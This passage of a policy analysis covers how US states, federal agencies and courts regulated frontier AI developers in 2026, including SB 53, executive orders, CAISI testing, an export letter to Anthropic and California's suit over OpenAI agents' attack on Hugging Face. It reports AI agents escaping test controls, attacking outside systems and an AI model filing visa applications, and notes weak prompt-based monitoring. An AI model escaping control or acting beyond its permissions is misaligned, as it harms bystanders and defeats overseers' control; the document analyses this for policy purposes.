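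The laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, officials can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. In Illinois, a federal rule could replace the whole act, but only if it also required independent audits. Congress or a federal agency could therefore reduce the duplication without preempting the states, if the federal rule were at least as strict.

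A broader objection is that frontier AI should be a federal responsibility. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, still thinks so and told Mission Local that he did not regret his position. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Springfield Business Journal. Khanna may be right that the federal government is better placed to act, but state legislators could decide only whether their own states would.

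Other critics say the laws demand too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Hugging Face case supports this criticism. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An auditor under Illinois's law would have a legal right to the materials it needed, though only to check compliance with that law.

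Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies produce evidence can help with both problems. Several of the paper's writers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, so they know the subject well but are close to the companies and the agency involved. Their defence is persuasive for a new technology, but it depends on the state receiving useful evidence. In its first year, SB 53 did not require a report on the best-known loss of control by an AI company.

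Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and has an interest in its reputation, and nobody can test the claim. The bill's audits might have exposed weak controls before July, or they might have focused on something else. Newsom's office responded to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 provides for yearly advice on who it should cover, but not on what counts as an incident, and only the legislature can act on that advice.

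OpenAI's request for a stronger law has also met with suspicion. Fortune raised the concern that tougher rules could protect established companies from new competitors. The revenue threshold partly addresses this by sparing smaller developers from writing frameworks and, in Illinois, from paying for audits. But it would not help a well-funded rival that had just crossed $500 million in revenue, and a broader duty to report incidents would apply to smaller frontier developers as well. Still, sending a short notice after a model escapes its developer's control would take little work for these smaller developers, and their models could be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

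## What federal agencies have done without a new statute

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois allow federal rules to replace some of the duties they impose. By early December 2026, no federal agency had issued general safety rules for frontier developers. Agencies have tried to oversee frontier models under presidential orders issued in 2023 and 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export law against a single developer, which took two models offline in response.

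### The powers agencies already have

Without a new statute, an agency has to rely on powers that Congress gave it for other purposes, or on companies' consent.

| Tool | Does it bind developers? | How an agency can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule issued after public notice and comment | Yes, if a statute authorises it | By going through the same procedure again | A reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 and never finished |
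| Guidance | No | At any time | The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 |
| Enforcement of a general statute | Yes, one company at a time | By dropping the case or reopening the order | Federal Trade Commission cases over false claims about AI |
| Voluntary agreement | Only while the company chooses to take part | By ending the agreement | CAISI's tests of new models |

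The Federal Trade Commission enforces the broadest general statute, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. If a developer advertised a safeguard and then left it out, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. But it could not make the developer promise a safeguard, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Its orders can also be short-lived. In 2024 the commission issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, but set it aside in December 2025 under new leadership.

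Other agencies have strong powers over particular products. The Food and Drug Administration can review AI in a medical device, and the car-safety regulator can order a recall of faulty driving software. A general-purpose model doesn't fit any of these product categories, so no agency has clear authority over the model itself.

### How courts limit new rules under old statutes

For forty years, courts made it easier for agencies to apply old statutes to new problems. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, though they can still give weight to an agency's expertise and must respect a statute that expressly leaves a decision to the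 agency.

A stricter test, the major questions doctrine, applies to decisions of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed "clear congressional authorization" to make power companies shift from coal to cleaner energy. A broadly worded clause in an old statute was not enough. Earlier that year the Court had blocked a workplace-safety rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested for COVID-19.

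A rule requiring a licence for every new frontier model would probably fail this test, because the industry is huge, the issue is politically prominent, and Congress has debated licensing without enacting it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would immediately block a permitting system that had no plausible basis in statute. A rule that only required a few companies to hand over information would be more likely to pass, especially if a statute expressly let the agency collect it.

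Neither doctrine prevents an agency from publishing guidance or signing voluntary agreements, since these impose no duties. The doctrines therefore push agencies towards the tools least able to produce a safety requirement. A gridlocked Congress cannot amend the statute to reverse a court's narrow reading.

### The 2023 order and its reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, most of it instructed the government rather than companies. The main exception relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies for that purpose.

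Under this authority, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful models with possible military uses. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

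The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel reports from companies. In September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a computing cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions from the bureau. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

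This reporting duty would have been legally enforceable, because wilfully withholding information under the Defense Production Act is a crime. A company had to disclose its test results, however alarming, but it did not have to meet a safety standard or delay a release.

Critics thought a statute for mobilising industry in emergencies was a poor basis for monitoring a commercial technology. The bureau answered that the government needed to know whether the defence industry could obtain and rely on these models. The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* between the order and the proposed rule, so the bureau could no longer expect judges to defer to its reading of the act. The rule might have survived a legal challenge anyway, since the act gives the president wide discretion to collect information and the cost to companies was small, but no court ever ruled on it.

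The public comment period closed in October 2024, a few weeks before the presidential election. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. Commerce never finalized the rule. The order had been in effect for less than 15 months, and Commerce had taken more than ten of them to propose the rule.

A final rule would have been harder to revoke than the order, though the new Congress could have used its fast-track procedure to overturn a rule issued in the last months of Biden's term. The order's computing threshold remained in state law after the order was revoked.

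### CAISI's testing agreements

The voluntary part of Biden's AI policy outlasted the compulsory part. In August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their new models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and continued the testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

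The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's tests had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can be competent, but OpenAI chose to give them access, fix the flaws and tell the public. CAISI could not have ordered a fix or delayed the product.

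### The 2026 order, step by step

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, which put pressure on the White House to do more. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. President Trump dropped a planned signing in May and signed a milder version on June 2.

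The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a review process. They first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and decide what level of ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". The order sets no threshold based on computing power, revenue or anything else.

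After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency, the intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered. A developer can ask for a decision while still building a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools.

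The order's 30-day provision doesn't mention the public, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Just Security notes that the order also doesn't specify how long the trusted partners' early access lasts or when anyone else can use the model. A covered model could therefore stay with a small group for much longer than 30 days, or reach the public soon after the partners receive it.

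Developers do not have to take any of these steps. The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not require a developer to fix or withhold a dangerous model, and it sets no penalty for refusing a test.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone build a biological weapon or for tending to escape its developer's control. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift from AI safety towards security. It also warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

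### A framework available only to participants

The White House said on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. The next day it held staff-level meetings with companies to go over the contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, according to The Next Web, but the White House has withheld it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has seen it.

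According to a leaked term reported in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. This limits what the process can do about models whose weights anyone can download. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

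Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August meeting, but that doesn't mean the companies submitted models for testing. There appears to be no public list of participants in the framework or record of what the tests found. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so it may have changed less than its secrecy suggests.

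The best-documented case of cooperation came before the framework was complete. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it limited the release at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch by July 8, so the request delayed general access by about two weeks. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default (RANE, 2026).

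### The order that did bind a developer

Before OpenAI agreed to that request, the government had already imposed a requirement on another developer. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

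Officials acted after another company warned them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

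Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. The procedure is quick because Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and the usual form of court review.

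The legal basis for applying export rules to an AI model is doubtful. The rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

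Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond. Commerce could argue that access may eventually transfer some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay calls this unpersuasive because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

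An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. After *Loper Bright*, the department could not count on a judge to accept its new reading of export law. But it withdrew the restrictions a week after the suit, which may have made the case moot. Commerce could still send another letter on the same theory.

This letter is the closest any agency has come to limiting the release of a frontier model on safety grounds. It was legally enforceable, but it lasted only 18 days and set no standard that other developers could follow. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know which model capabilities concern the government.

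### The accord and the task force

In autumn 2026 the administration secured promises from AI companies and created a new body, but it made no new rules. On September 29, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

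Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

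The most concrete plan is a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. The task force took up the subject after a test model from Anthropic submitted visa applications. Its leaders said they would not tolerate late notice, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" from companies, according to Stan. They cited no statute that would let them punish a late report. Ferguson's agency could pursue a company that deceived the public about an incident, but would have a harder case against one that stayed silent. Unlike the state laws, the federal plan so far has no legal deadline or fine.

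### Whether voluntary testing binds in practice

Critics on the left and right argue that the 2026 process is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order effectively made approval mandatory before release. Both cite the government's shutoff of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later. A developer that has seen the government shut off a competitor's product has good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

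Fear may not be companies' only reason to cooperate. Just Security argues that the leading developers also gain from cooperating, because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. OpenAI's decision fits both explanations. If self-interest is the main reason, a developer may stop cooperating when a delay would hurt it more than losing the government's goodwill.

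The testing itself may well be competent. The NSA knows more about offensive hacking than any state agency, and its testers can examine the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Keeping the benchmark secret also has some technical value, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. The agencies can also revise the benchmark whenever models change, without a new law or public comments. California's law has none of these advantages, but it imposes duties that a court can enforce.

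But nobody outside the process can check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get a valuable head start. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's. It has no proof that this has happened, but the present secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

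Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so developers would at least know whether they were under review. The unpublished reasons for the export letter to Anthropic also matter. If other models really had the same weaknesses, restricting one company did little for safety, and if they didn't, other developers could have learned from those weaknesses.

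The voluntary process is not a safety requirement, because a developer that ignores it breaks no law. It does influence the largest American companies, but that influence depends on threats that a court could weaken and on orders that the next president can revoke alone, as Trump revoked Biden's. The process is probably more competent than durable, and its competence is unproven outside cybersecurity.

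Some changes to the testing of AI models would not need Congress. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres to assess models independently of the NSA, and wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends putting CAISI in charge of evaluation and having Congress define each agency's role by statute. The federation's changes would make the tests easier to trust, but making the tests compulsory for every frontier developer would almost certainly take a statute, which gridlock has so far prevented.

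## Lawsuits as a source of safety requirements

A court does not need a new statute to hold a frontier developer responsible for harm. Negligence, product liability and public nuisance are old doctrines that apply to any business, and state attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws that predate AI. Some plaintiffs have sued because Congress did not act. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff concerned about AI's effects on Hawaii cites federal inaction as a reason for bringing a product liability case.

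### How a case can produce a requirement

| Outcome | What it can demand | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence judgment | Payment for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | The parties, though a published appeal decision guides later cases |
| Product-defect ruling | Payment for harm from an unsafe design or a missing warning | The parties, with the same effect on later cases |
| Injunction | Specific conduct, which the court can enforce by punishing contempt | The defendant |
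| Settlement with conduct terms | Whatever the two sides agree | The companies that sign |

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose better isolation for a test system costs $2 million a year and would remove a 1 percent yearly chance of a break-in that costs other companies $500 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so a developer that skips the isolation is negligent under this test.

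A company cannot fully defend itself by showing that its competitors skip the same precaution. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on prompts or other AI systems to control the models they are testing. A court could find this practice inadequate even though it is common.

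Product liability concerns the product a company sold rather than the company's behaviour. Depending on the state, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The National Law Review suggests that AI developers may argue these tests do not fit, because nobody can trace a particular answer to particular programming. This is a real difficulty for complaints about how a model reasons, but less of one for complaints about a missing safeguard, such as an age check, because a plaintiff can show that the safeguard was feasible without explaining what happened inside the model.

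### Why most cases leave no general rule

Only about 1 percent of federal civil cases reach trial, and most of the others end in settlement or dismissal. General rules come mostly from appeals, since even a trial may decide little beyond the case itself. A jury normally gives a verdict without reasons, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) why companies that are sued can often shape precedent in their favour. They can settle the cases that might set a damaging precedent and fight the ones they expect to win. A family that sues once has little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future plaintiffs. Frontier developers face many suits and can afford to settle, so appeal decisions may favour them more than the underlying law would suggest.

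### California v. OpenAI

The most important test so far began on November 16, 2026, when California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over their agents' July attack on Hugging Face.

California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring but did not provide them. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Public nuisance suits the facts better than product liability would, because the models were experimental and OpenAI had not sold them.

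The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint does not cite SB 53, but the statute could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a practice can be "unlawful" if it breaks another statute. The central allegations, that OpenAI misled the public and ignored its own internal policies, do not depend on SB 53.

The state's investigation has already revealed information that SB 53 did not, including at least 53 losses of control. OpenAI has admitted 80 or more in total, according to the complaint. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a judge to order fuller disclosure and can question employees under oath. No court has tested the allegations yet.

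The state wants the court to make the defendants stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, pay restitution, give up any resulting profits, and each pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, Xinhua reported. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

A judge could count violations differently. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts treated individual misleading brochures and other communications as separate violations, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. California could try to count OpenAI's statements about its safeguards the same way. A court order could also specify how OpenAI must test its next model, which even a large fine would not do. In August OpenAI said it was building more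 isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. An order could make those voluntary measures mandatory, and OpenAI would then need the court's permission to drop them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. That other labs share the problem is a weak legal defence, for the same reason that the tugboat company's was. But it has some force as a criticism of lawsuits, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue the same practices.

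The case is at its earliest stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta had only the filing to announce in his November 22 newsletter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. OpenAI can still ask the judge to dismiss the claims.

The nuisance claim is less predictable because courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends beyond traditional subjects such as polluted water and blocked roads. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. They held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. That suit began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A case against OpenAI that took as long would finish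 in 2045, although a judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner.

### Wider demands from Florida and from campaigners

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before California did, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It is asking for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), four times the amount in California's suit.

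The Florida Attorney General's complaint concerns dependence, harm to children and the collection of their data, so a victory might do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Florida's government is Republican, so suits against AI developers are not confined to Democratic states.

The broadest demand came on November 12, when four nonprofits asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company from developing or deploying any new model, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction.

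The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They probably say this to show that they have a right to sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice. Even if the groups can sue, they are unlikely to win a complete halt, because California judges can decline to issue an injunction that would require them to settle complex economic policy, as a freeze on the whole industry would. A narrower order about particular tests or safeguards would be easier to defend.

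### Whether a chatbot is a product

Private plaintiffs have so far sued mostly over chatbots' effects on vulnerable people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to accept that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

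The ruling encouraged other plaintiffs but did not become a general rule. It was a trial judge's decision about whether the case could continue, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the product question in that case.

In October 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits were probably one reason, but California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and senators had proposed a ban for minors. It is impossible to say which of these was decisive.

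The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. About five weeks later, OpenAI introduced parental controls while denying that it was liable. During those weeks, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about its products' interactions with children. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) notes that both were then reviewing OpenAI's planned corporate restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wanted the company to verify users' ages. OpenAI may therefore have introduced the controls to satisfy two officials who could obstruct its plans, as well as to limit what it might owe the family.

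More suits followed, including seven in California in November 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Some concern how developers test models before release. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing on its GPT-4o model into one week to keep up with competitors. If a jury found this careless and an appeals court upheld the verdict, developers would have a legal reason to test for longer, though they still would not know how long is enough.

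People who never used the product have also sued. One woman alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, and that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Such claims are more relevant to frontier safety because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would be bystanders. They are also harder to win because the developer can argue that the person who did the harm is responsible.

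### Regulation by settlement

Settlements can contain detailed rules that no legislature has passed. California obtained one from OpenAI in October 2025 without suing. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico). The committee can halt a release, which is closer to a limit on release than anything in SB 53.

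The agreement also has weaknesses. The committee belongs to OpenAI, and it did not prevent the July incident, which happened during testing rather than after a release. Bonta had leverage because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and he has authority over charitable assets. He has no comparable leverage over Google or Meta. Outsiders cannot readily enforce the terms either. In an appeal published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition could only ask Bonta to revisit the agreement and assess whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments.

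The 1998 tobacco settlement is the best example of a settlement that set rules of conduct for almost a whole industry. Individual smokers had sued for about 40 years and collected almost nothing. Beginning with Mississippi in 1994, states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1998, a national tobacco bill fell three votes short of ending a filibuster, and that November the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, close their joint research and lobbying bodies, and publish internal documents.

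The settlement probably reduced smoking, though largely through its side effects. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. The settlement also paid for a youth advertising campaign called "truth". Teenage smoking fell from 25.3 to 18.0 percent between 1999 and 2002, and Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for 22 percent of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points. States spent most of their payments on things other than tobacco control. They also had to pass new laws to stop companies outside the settlement from undercutting those that had signed, so litigation did not entirely replace legislation.

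The opioid settlements contain more technical rules. Under a $26 billion agreement that became final in 2022, three drug distributors must send data on pharmacies' orders to an independent clearinghouse, which helps detect suspicious orders that no single distributor could recognise. A similar body for AI could collect reports of agents escaping from tests at different companies. But pharmacists soon complained that the distributors' automatic limits, which pharmacists were not allowed to see, also blocked legitimate prescriptions. By the time the agreement became final, more than two decades after opioid prescribing began to climb, illicit fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths.

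A few companies dominate frontier AI, as they do tobacco, so a group of attorneys general could reach most of the industry through one settlement, without Congress. They would need a case strong enough to make the companies negotiate, and the tobacco companies faced decades of evidence about millions of deaths.

### Whether liability changes conduct

The best evidence that liability changes companies' behaviour comes from medicine, and it does not always show improvements in safety. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990 a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap polymer for the implants. DuPont won nearly every case but spent heavily on its defence, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents on implants then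 fell by about a third relative to patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most such suits.

Liability led suppliers here to withdraw from a useful market. Galasso and Luo counted patents, so their study cannot show whether patients became safer. An AI developer might likewise stop serving hospitals or small software firms if a single customer's accident could cost more than the business was worth. Research by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore suggests that the amount of liability matters. In 1993 they found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less.

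Studies of malpractice suits against doctors measure safety more directly. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses a natural experiment in US military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment but their family members could. Doctors spent about 5 percent less on hospital care for the patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on the outcomes measured. The threat of a lawsuit had apparently led doctors to order extra tests and procedures with little benefit.

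Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reached a different conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), finding that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no link between greater liability risk and better care. The evidence for deterrence in medicine is therefore weak overall, with some good studies on each side.

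Evidence from medical malpractice may understate the effect of lawsuits on AI developers. Insurance pays most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on their own record. A frontier developer bears more of its own losses and can change one system for all its users. It also has more to lose from bad publicity, particularly if it plans to go public.

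Legislatures can also influence how many suits are filed. In *The Litigation State* (2010), Sean Farhang found that Congress was more likely to encourage private suits, for example by letting winning plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees, when it was at odds with the president. Members who distrusted the president's agencies preferred to let citizens enforce the law. Such incentives do increase the number of suits. Federal job discrimination suits nearly tripled in the 1990s after Congress allowed larger awards, although a new disability law also contributed.

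Farhang describes the kind of divided government that begins in January 2027. If the state frontier laws allowed private suits, enforcement would depend less on who is attorney general, but more suits would not necessarily make AI models safer. Farhang's evidence covers only how many suits are filed and why legislators encourage them.

### Late, uneven and badly suited to catastrophes

The objection that courts act only after someone has suffered harm is usually true of claims for damages but less true of injunctions. California sued after an attack that exposed five customer datasets but injured nobody, and it is asking for an order to prevent something worse. Courts can respond to near misses like this if someone outside the company finds out about them. Hugging Face itself noticed the July attack, but nobody could have sued over the incidents OpenAI kept private without knowing about them.

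Differences between states are a smaller problem for safety than for fairness. The same conduct might be a nuisance in California and lawful in Oklahoma, but a developer that has to isolate its tests properly to satisfy a California judge will not build a weaker system elsewhere. However, a company that cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable may spend too much on precautions that look good to a jury and too little on ones that work, especially if the judge also knows little about the technology.

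Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for liability. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and badly when companies could not pay for the harm they cause. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million because it cannot lose more than it has. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the developer would expect to save money by going without it.

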